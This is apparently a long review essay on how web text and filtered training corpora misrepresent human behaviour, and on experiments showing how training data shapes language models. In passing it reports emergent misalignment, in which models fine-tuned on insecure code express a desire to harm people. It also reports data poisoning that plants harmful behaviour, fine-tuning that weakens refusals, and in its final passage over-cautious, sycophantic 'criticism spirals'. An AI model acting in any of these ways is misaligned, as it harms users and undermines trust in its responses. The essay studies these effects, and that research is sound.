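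These recordings show how much is missing from the written record, but not whether the missing part is kinder. Experiments in which people flamed more in typed discussions than face to face are some evidence that unrecorded speech is milder, at least between strangers. Palmer and Schneier support their claim about reconciliations over the telephone only with argument. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same quarrels online and offline and count how many ended in an apology that left no public text.

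Routine help also leaves little trace in records. A man who holds a ladder for his neighbor might just say "got it" and go home. Even a recording of the conversation would contain little sign of what he did, so transcripts of everyday speech would recover only some of the kindness missing from online records.

### Languages that people mainly speak

Some communities leave little text because they seldom write their language. Swiss German, for example, has no standard written form. When researchers recorded older speakers for *Social Reminiscence in Older Adults' Everyday Conversations*, their assistants had to translate each recording word by word into standard German before analysis. A model trained on the transcripts would learn what the speakers talked about, but not how they sounded in Swiss German.

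Swiss German speakers can write down what they know in standard German. Communities without a widely used written language can't do this so easily, and much of what they know may reach the internet only through outsiders, if at all. This could include how to farm a particular hillside, settle a feud, or shame someone into repaying a debt. Models would then have the least information about how people keep the peace in places where they do it by talking. This is a plausible inference rather than a measured result, and the unwritten customs may be harsh as well as kind.

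### Records that flatter

The omissions described so far seem mostly to hide good conduct, but there is also evidence that written language is rather positive. Dodds and colleagues (2015) had native speakers rate thousands of the most common words in ten languages by how happy each made them feel. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every collection of text in the study, including books and tweets.

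This is consistent with the counts of murders and hugs. Weddings and murders are both unusual enough to write about, and a language can have more pleasant words than unpleasant ones even if its newspapers cover crime heavily. But ratings of single words are a poor measure of how people treat each other. For example, "Your friends only pretend to love you" consists mostly of neutral or pleasant words. The study also didn't measure how happy people's lives were, so it can't show that text is more cheerful than life.

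Psychologists who study self-presentation, or how people manage the impression they make, give a more direct reason to expect flattery, having found that people select flattering material for their posts. Someone may post one photograph out of thirty, and announce the job she got but not the four that rejected her. Her posts are misleading as a whole even though each one is true. In the web counts, similarly, "won the academy award" appears more than three times as often as "nominated for the academy award".

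This is compatible with Back et al.'s finding that profiles reveal something of people's real personalities, because profiles can flatter everyone and still show who is more outgoing.

Youyou and colleagues (2015) obtained a similar result without using any text. They predicted people's personalities from the pages those people had liked on Facebook. The predictions correlated more strongly with people's own questionnaire answers than their friends' judgments did (0.56 compared with 0.49). So even a list of liked pages can carry a good deal of accurate information about a person.

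But the program first had to learn which likes go with which questionnaire scores, and those scores gave it an outside standard to correct against. If every extravert liked the same unpleasant joke page, the program would learn that liking the page is a sign of extraversion. A language model in pretraining has only the text, so it can't use this method to learn that a group of people is nicer than its posts.

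### Searches are candid but hard to interpret

Search logs have the opposite problem from profiles. Stephens-Davidowitz is right that people have one less reason to lie when they type in private. A man who tells a pollster he is content with his marriage may search for how to leave it. He also has to type what he wants to know to get a useful answer.

However, searching for something is different from believing it or doing it. The man may be worried about his sister's marriage, or have seen a film about divorce. Someone who searches for a racist joke might want to laugh at it, report it or find out why a colleague was fired for telling it. Even when a search does express a wish, most people have wishes they never act on. A log of private impulses would make people look worse than a record of what they did, even if both were accurate.

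People also search mostly for what they don't know. Someone who has doubts about immigrants may look up crime figures, while someone who has hated them for decades feels no need to. Search records could therefore exaggerate passing anxieties and miss settled prejudices.

Comparing regions is safer than estimating totals. If searches for a slur are twice as common in one region as in another, and people in both regions search for similar reasons, the difference may reveal something about attitudes that a survey would miss. In the earlier formula, the number of searches per prejudiced person cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in both places, but researchers would need to know it to estimate how many people in either region are prejudiced.

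### How much the kind of record matters

The differences between kinds of record can be very large. *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (Haber, 2015) compared the writing of about 263,000 Twitter users with emails from the energy company Enron and with blogs, forums and wikis that employees of another large company wrote for their colleagues. Swearing was 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business text. Words about religion were 19 times as common, while words about jobs were less than half as common.

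Haber also ran the text through software that infers personality from word choice. An openness score that was high for a Twitter user would have been low for someone writing in a wiki. The scores were stable, since a block of about 200 consecutive tweets usually placed a person within 10 percentile points of the result from 2,000. But a stable score can still be misleading, because more tweets would improve the estimate of how someone tweets without showing how the same person writes to a manager.

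He couldn't compare the same people across different media, so part of the gap may come from differences between people who use Twitter and people who work in offices. The business writers also had an employer who might object to swearing, and the ratio of 70 is so high partly because they hardly swore. Their emails could easily make them look more courteous than they were at home, and the tweets could make the people who wrote them look coarser.

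Whether a corpus makes people look better or worse than they are depends on which kinds of records it contains and in what proportions, so no single correction would make online text representative of people. Giving hostile posts less weight would make comment threads more representative, but it would make a collection of profile pages even more flattering.

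## Audits of the text that models are trained on

Most language models whose developers describe their training data are trained mainly on web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that a small California nonprofit has published since 2008. Researchers have audited the archive and some of the corpora that developers make from it. For these corpora, they can see whose text is lost at each step between the web and the model.

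### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl's staff don't regard the archive as a copy of the web, or even as a representative sample. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer, who called the claim that the archive contains the entire web "absolutely not true". In August 2023, Common Crawl's database listed 25 billion addresses, but each monthly crawl stopped at about three billion pages.

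The crawler chooses pages mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a site to all the others. A site scores higher when many others link to it, directly or through a few steps, and Wikipedia always scores high. The crawler is more likely to include high-scoring sites and collects more of their pages. It may never collect a diary that nobody links to.

Websites can also block the crawler. A growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do so to keep their work out of AI training, and Facebook and other large social platforms blocked it long before. Common Crawl therefore mostly lacks text like the relatively toxic Facebook comments that Kim and colleagues collected, as well as the birthday wishes people post there.

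Most of the pages Common Crawl collects come from obscure sites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of the pages Common Crawl had captured. In August 2026, the least central 99% of sites held 70.5% of these pages. These sites included those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. People who want customers have good reason to be polite on their own websites, so much of the raw web is probably friendlier than a comment thread, and may make the people who wrote it seem friendlier than they are.

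### Language, duplicates and short lines

Developers filter Common Crawl's web archive before training because it is full of menus, error messages and pornography. Google's C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), made from the April 2019 crawl, is one of the most widely reused filtered versions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reconstructed C4 at several stages of filtering.

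| Stage of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

Only about 11% of the English tokens reached the final corpus. The table also doesn't count the text in other languages, which was removed first. According to Baack, the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl are English only. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 37.3% of the pages with enough text contained no English and another 25.0% mixed English with another language. An English-only filter would therefore drop more than a third of the pages, and probably some of the mixed ones.

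Filters meant to select English text can also remove pages written in English. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, then applied ten common filters to other pages from the same sites. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser test for English. Some of the removed pages repeated their content in Chinese or another language, and others contained foreign names that caused detection errors.

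C4 has very little text from some countries with many English speakers. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of a sample of its pages came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. The true gap is smaller, because a business in Lagos may rent space on an American server.

Developers also remove duplicates. About half of the addresses in each monthly crawl had appeared in an earlier one, so a developer who combined several crawls without this step would count well-connected sites many times over. Removing copies also reduces the weight of widely repeated false stories. But methods that remove near-copies may also delete expressions of routine kindness. People tend to offer condolences in similar phrases, so a hundred such messages could shrink to a handful.

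C4's other cleaning rules delete lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark, and then pages with fewer than five sentences. The rules target menus and buttons, but they also delete "Thank you." and "You idiot." when either is on a line of its own. Casual conversation is often short and badly punctuated, so these rules probably remove more of it than of essays or news.

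### Whose text a blocklist removes

The last filter in the table deletes any page that contains one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", including a court judgment that quotes a single obscenity. The list's original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. In C4, the filter removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

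Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into groups by vocabulary. The largely sexual groups held only 31% of the pages. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to have been deleted. The researchers read a sample of these pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

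"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" also estimated each page's dialect, using software trained on tweets. C4's blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Still, the blocklist isn't the main reason that C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the final corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must come from earlier steps, from who publishes web pages, or from the software's failure to recognize the dialect outside tweets.

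### Reddit votes and quality filters

Another way to clean a corpus is to let people choose the pages. For GPT-2, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. WebText left out the comments on those posts, so it doesn't directly reflect the rudeness of Reddit's threads or readers' fondness for fairly rude comments.

OpenAI didn't release WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined OpenWebText, a public imitation built from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sources were news organizations such as the BBC and the Guardian. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29, but professional journalists wrote many of the pages they voted for.

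For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, books and Wikipedia from random Common Crawl pages, then kept more of the Common Crawl pages that resembled the first three sources. Gururangan and colleagues built a replica of this filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because each school's location shows what kind of community the writers live in.

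The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, though each effect was modest. A 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree was associated with a one-point rise in the average score, and so was a doubling of home values. Together, the characteristics of the schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

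Subject and style made more difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. This penalty is small, but people use these words to apologize, thank each other and trade insults. A filter that penalizes these words will remove some of the evidence of how people treat each other, both good and bad.

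High scores didn't indicate truth or literary merit either. The filter scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally and rated fan fiction above Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry.

Nearly all the quality filters that Lucy and colleagues studied kept a larger share of individuals' websites than of organizations' websites, although the researchers had expected the filters to prefer organizations' more polished sites. For example, a set of rules developed for a model called Gopher removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Company pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The claim that filters replace personal writing with corporate writing is therefore too simple.

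But the individuals whose pages scored well were often professionals. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages, the GPT-3 filter retained 38% of pages by news correspondents. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring tenth, it deleted 33% of pages by home inspectors. A filter modeled on Wikipedia alone deleted 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the average rate. Another filter, modeled on the pages that Wikipedia cites, deleted 21% of pages from a group of sites whose owners typically used words such as "blog" and "like". Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so their results don't show how much personal writing remains after several filters in sequence.

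### Hateful text before and after filtering

In an early audit, *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's late 2020 crawl. The detectors flagged similar shares of the pages (4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38%), but often not the same pages. One picked up racial slurs, another also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the third flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

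Luccioni and Viviano then divided the pages into thirds according to how well a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict their text. Some developers use this measure, called perplexity, to pick out good writing. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.73% of the whole sample but only 0.08% of the most Wikipedia-like third. The share of pages flagged for hate speech hardly changed, falling from 4.02% to 3.47% by one detector and rising from 5.24% to 5.77% by another.

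Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, found the same pattern with a better method. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer public corpus. The labels separated "toxic" pages, which promote something harmful, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it. For example, a news report about a riot would be topical, while a call to start one would be toxic.

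| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The filters clearly reduced sexual material. But pages that promoted hate or violence were at least as common in the filtered corpora as in the raw crawl. This doesn't mean that filters removed no hateful pages, because they removed a great many pages of every kind:

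share after filtering = share before × (fraction of hateful pages kept / fraction of all pages kept)

C4's filtering kept about a third of the English documents. If the hateful share rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, the filtering must have kept about half of the hateful ones. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are rounded and the samples may come from different crawls. Still, the calculation shows how a filter can delete millions of hateful pages without reducing the hateful share of the corpus.

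Blocklists and quality filters are poorly suited to finding hatred. Most of them check only for length, grammar and listed words, so a long, grammatical racist essay that avoids those words can pass. They also discard many shopping pages, which presumably contain less hatred than almost anything else on the web.

The fall from about 5% in 2020 to 0.2% in Mendu and colleagues' audit doesn't mean that the web became kinder, because the methods measured different things. The earlier detectors were trained on social media and reacted largely to words, while Mendu and colleagues assessed whether a page as a whole promoted hatred. On a test set of 491 expert-labeled pages, their method missed about four in ten of those that promoted hate or violence. It could also count a long, civil discussion with one vicious comment as harmless. None of these detectors measured ordinary rudeness, such as sarcasm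 or contempt, which is much of what makes a flame war unpleasant.

Subject to those limits, the audits weaken Palmer and Schneier's argument because hateful pages were a small part of the web that crawlers can reach even before filtering. This is partly because the large social platforms block crawlers, and much of the rest of the web consists of pages from shops and local businesses. Filtering removes a lot of objectionable text, but the text it reliably makes rarer is mostly sexual.

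Pages that discuss hate and violence without promoting them were almost three times as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl (last row of the table), because filtered corpora contain more news, legal and health content. News reports concentrate on crime and conflict for the reasons that Gordon and Van Durme describe. A filter that selects well-written journalism could therefore make people look more violent than they are, even if every article is accurate and polite.

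Formal text can also give a slanted picture of particular groups. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Positive words made up 73.2% of these words for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles, so how the corpus portrays a group depends on which publishers the corpus includes.

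Together, the steps change who appears in the text much more than how much hatred it contains. Filtered web text probably misrepresents people mainly by making them look more formal, more educated and more English-speaking than they are.

### Pages that AI wrote

A growing part of the web is AI output rather than a record of human behavior. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text written or edited by AI, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

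AI detectors make mistakes, so the researchers combined two of them and corrected for their errors. Pages from before 2022 were especially useful for this, because almost any that a detector flagged had to be a false alarm. But the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and AI only revised. It is also a share of pages, so the share of tokens could be higher or lower.

AI text is most common on the kinds of pages that already dominate these corpora. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages, compared with 17.0% of pages without English, and on 29.5% of pages on .com sites, compared with about 6% on American government and university sites. Sites with few links from other sites accounted for almost four fifths of the increase in AI text. Quality filters that select for established news and research may exclude much of this text, although its fluent prose could also help it pass.

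The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied websites that appeared between 2022 and 2025, using copies saved by the Internet Archive. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the study found that AI had written all or part of about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025. Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages in the July 2026 crawl dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random sample.

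Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web and found support for two: that the web's content was becoming more alike in meaning and that its tone was becoming more positive. They found no significant evidence that the web was becoming less accurate or less varied in style, according to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026).

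The shift in tone works against the bias that Palmer and Schneier describe. A recent crawl will contain many cheerful pages that reflect the tone of earlier chatbots. Training on these pages could lead a model to portray people more favorably, even though the record of human behavior has not become more accurate.

### The rest of the mix, and what companies don't disclose

Baack reports that since 2020 most developers have supplemented web crawls with smaller collections they consider high-quality, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% an expanded version of WebText, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Baack puts Common Crawl's share at more than 80% of the tokens. Both figures can be right if OpenAI repeated the smaller collections more often during training.

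The Wikipedia articles and books added to training data have their own imbalances. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of people write most of Wikipedia and that its editors are disproportionately male and urban. The most common authors in one large collection of books were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's stories. Novels include some of the private conversation that the web lacks, such as apologies and reconciliations, but this conversation is invented, usually for plots that need conflict.

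Outsiders can't check the text that the leading commercial models are trained on. Baack notes that, for competitive reasons, OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's pretraining data and Meta disclosed nothing about Llama 2's. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, so their data may not have the same gaps as Common Crawl. Meta, for example, owns Facebook, so it can collect comments there without the permission an outside crawler would need. A company could also license a forum's entire archive, or filter hostility far more carefully than C4's makers did. The audits of C4 and FineWeb would then be a poor guide to what its models were trained on.

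## Experiments that change the training text

Audits can show what a corpus contains, but not what a model learns from it. To find that out, researchers train models that differ only in their training text and compare the results. The theory of how a model learns from many authors gives some idea of what to expect.

### How a model weighs its authors

Kang and colleagues' formula for dialogue averages over every possible speaker. If a corpus has only a few types of author, the average becomes a sum over those types:

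p(text | context) = Σ p(type | context) × p(text | type, context)

The first factor is the chance that a given type of author is writing, given the context. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

p(type | context) ∝ (the type's share of tokens) × p(context | type)

The share counts tokens rather than people, so prolific authors get extra weight. But even a large share has little effect in contexts where that type of author seldom writes.

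In this invented example, hostile authors wrote 10% of the texts in a corpus, and all the texts are the same length. Half of the hostile authors' texts contain an insult, compared with 1% of everyone else's. Polite thanks open 0.1% of the hostile authors' texts and 5% of everyone else's. Rude openings appear in 5% of the hostile authors' texts and 0.1% of everyone else's. The first column of figures shows how often a model that had learned this corpus perfectly would go on to write an insult. The second shows how often it would do so if hostile authors had written 20% of the texts.

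| Prompt | Chance of an insult, 10% hostile authors | Chance of an insult, 20% hostile authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Polite opening | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Rude opening | 43% | 46% |

After a polite opening, the chance that a hostile author is writing falls from 10% to about 0.2%. Doubling the hostile text nearly doubles the insults when there is no prompt, but makes almost no difference after a polite opening. An experiment on training text can therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on the prompts.

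Real models only approximate this arithmetic. They also apply what they learn in one context to others, sometimes in surprising ways. The persona account is a proposed explanation for this.

### From many characters to one assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the full account of the theory that post-training selects one of a model's many personas, the Assistant. Even a base model can play a rough version of this character if developers show it some written conversations between a user and a helpful Assistant, then let it continue the next one. In the formula, these conversations are a context in which helpful authors are likely. Post-training makes the Assistant the default, so the model no longer needs the examples.

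On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues use the idea to explain a result called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security flaws into another person's program is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely in other contexts too. When users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the training didn't have this effect, because doing what a user asks isn't a sign of malice.

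Statements about a character can also change how a model plays it. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the training text contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German. What people write about AI systems could therefore affect how the Assistant behaves, even if nobody meant it as an instruction.

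The Assistant also seems to borrow from human characters. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the account, reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Researchers have found some of this borrowing inside GPT-4o, where the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Training on bad code seems to have made the model act like a kind of character it had already learned from its training text.

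If this account is right, a hostile corpus needn't produce a hostile chatbot, but later training can bring the hostile characters back by accident.

The account is hard to refute, however. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then immediately affirmed it. No ordinary human character would do this, but they attribute it to the model's limited skill at playing the Assistant. They also admit that current methods may be better at finding features that survive from pretraining than features that post-training creates, which would bias the evidence toward their account. They don't claim to know how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant character explains.

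### What toxicity filters cost

Early work on toxic output relied on RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020), which *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) describes as a collection of unfinished texts meant to draw toxic completions from GPT-2. Prompts like these put a model in contexts where hostile authors are likely, so they are good for detecting differences between models but exaggerate how rude a model is in ordinary use.

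The largest public experiment of this period used those prompts to measure the effect of filters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile, an open corpus with 22 sources. Their toxicity filter removed documents with a Perspective score above a cut-off, and their quality filter used a classifier that Google had built for its own models. They also reversed both filters, removing the least toxic or the best-written documents. The table shows how removing text from C4 affected the models' scores on question-answering tests.

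| Documents removed from C4 | Share of C4 kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| The lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| The highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text, as developers wanted. But they were also the worst at recognizing toxicity, which makes them less useful to moderators. They also did worse at question answering, perhaps partly because they had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved the scores. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because repeat runs were too expensive, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance.

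The filter also removed far more than clear abuse. At a cut-off of 0.5, it discarded about a quarter of C4, whereas Mendu and colleagues labeled only 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic. The two teams may have used different versions of C4, and Mendu and colleagues defined toxicity more narrowly. Even so, most of the discarded text was probably harmless or only coarse, which may be why removing it hurt performance.

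The quality filter improved performance but also made models write more toxic text, even though documents that score as high quality aren't generally more toxic than others. Books may partly explain this, because they are well written but contain a lot of swearing and sex.

Longpre and colleagues also removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile. Toxic output fell most when they removed Common Crawl, books, or web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Social sources made up only about 1% of the Pile, so removing them could hardly have had as much effect. In this corpus, then, the hostility that Palmer and Schneier worry about came less from comment threads than from books and ordinary web pages.

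### Training on popular posts

Favoring posts with many likes is another form of selection, one based on readers' reactions. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four open models on Twitter posts. The models had already completed their training and had between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. One copy of each model got "junk", meaning posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Another copy got posts of more than 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Every copy then got the same short instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests.

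The researchers report the most detail for Llama 3 8B, a model made by Meta. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | No tweets | Long, unpopular tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
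| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The fall in reasoning is the clearest result. Scores on science questions fell at every step as the share of junk tweets rose from none to all. Most errors came from answering without working through the problem. Short posts contain little reasoning to imitate, but length isn't the only cause. The gap between junk and control was 16.6 points when Xing and colleagues selected tweets by popularity alone, and 10.0 when they selected by length alone.

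The personality scores are harder to interpret. They come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in various situations. The psychopathy score rose sharply even after training on tweets that nobody had liked. Under a second definition of junk, based on superficial subjects and attention-seeking style, a model trained on a mixture with 80% junk scored 9.3 for psychopathy, while one trained on a mixture with no junk scored 25.8. These results are too erratic to establish that popular posts make a model more callous.

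Even after instruction training with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model was still 17.3 points below its original reasoning score. But this training was less extensive than a commercial developer's post-training. Developers are also unlikely to finish pretraining on nothing but tweets, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same posts would have when scattered through a large corpus. Xing and colleagues also didn't measure how hostile the tweets were, so their results are evidence that selecting for popularity can harm a model, but not that it does so by teaching hostility.

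### Adding abuse to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues tested hostile text more directly. They trained billion-parameter models from scratch on the same C4 text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what people say. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training text. Because the amount of C4 text stayed the same, any difference between the models came from the added posts. The researchers trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

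The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers tried several ways to correct the models after pretraining. Preference training teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones, and steering pushes its internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Correction | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
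|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The first row is direct evidence that hostility in the training text carries over to a base model, which is the last of the five claims that the case against online records depends on. But in every other row, the model trained on 4chan text wrote less toxic text than the one trained without it.

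Li and colleagues think that a model needs to see enough abuse to represent it clearly. A model represents far more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement by its greatest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1 in the model's internal space, so E is 0 when a feature overlaps with no others and 1 when it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, in which case steering the model away from toxicity damages those concepts too. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, adding examples of a rare feature reduced its overlap with the others. In the larger models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity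 of each attention head, one of the model's small processing units. Adding 4chan data to the training text raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one point, but more heads became highly accurate, and steering uses those heads.

Strong steering also worsened the 4chan model's predictions of ordinary text more than the C4 model's, so it is fairer to compare versions with similar damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model's advantage depends on the test. With weak steering, it had a toxicity score of 20.1, about the same as the C4 model's 20.4 with medium steering, and slightly less damage. On a second set of prompts, about minority groups, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic, scoring 16.3 against 28.3.

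The benefit of steering shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% of the text. Even 10% is far more abuse than a developer would normally include. Mendu and colleagues found that pages promoting hate or violence made up about 0.3% of C4. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the abuse already in developers' corpora matters.

A small share of the training text could still affect a model's behavior. Xing and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that people who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant harmful behavior that survived post-training. But that text was designed to manipulate a model, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary insults.

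### Rewriting and labeling harmful text

Developers can change how a model encounters harmful text instead of removing it or leaving it as it is. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to do this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They had another model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm, and turn the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They then turned the refusals into articles that explain the moral reasons for refusing.

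The researchers compared the models by measuring how often harmful requests succeeded. After standard safety training, every model refused nearly all of them. The models differed once the researchers trained them further on ordinary mathematics problems. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even though it is unrelated to safety.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
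|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with labels on harmful text | about 8% |

Removing everything harmful from the training text gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues think the model couldn't handle harmful requests because its training text contained nothing like them. But the safest text also covers fewer subjects, and this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

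The labels were special markers that the researchers inserted at random points in harmful passages. In the earlier formula, a marker becomes part of the context, so the model learns what harmful authors write and associates it with the marker. When the finished model writes, software can compare several possible continuations and discard those most likely to lead to a marker. Timing mattered a lot. When the researchers introduced the labels only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

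Earlier experiments also found that labels help, but more on some tests than others. Maini and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2023), who trained much smaller models on text marked with human preference scores and found that this produced less toxic output than fine-tuning did. Li and colleagues tested a method that adds a toxicity score to each passage. It cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on the prompts about minority groups, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts.

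Rewriting can misrepresent people in ways these safety tests can't detect. One original page was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which mentioned that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. It is better moral instruction, but the conversation never happened. A corpus with 100 billion tokens of rewritten text could make people seem more thoughtful about cruelty than they are.

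### What people write about AI

Text about AI is subject to the same selection as text about people. Users may be more likely to post a chatbot's foolish answers than its useful ones. If the persona account is right, this matters more than most gaps in the record, because a model could learn from such posts what kind of character it is supposed to play.

*llms roleplay characters* points out that the first chatbots of this kind had no record of earlier ones to learn from. Later ones could learn from what people had said about their predecessors. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, thinks this can lead newer versions of Claude into "criticism spirals", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*. In these spirals, they expect a user to be displeased and become too cautious. They may hedge, apologize too much or agree with the user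 when that isn't helpful. She traces this to training data full of complaints about earlier models.

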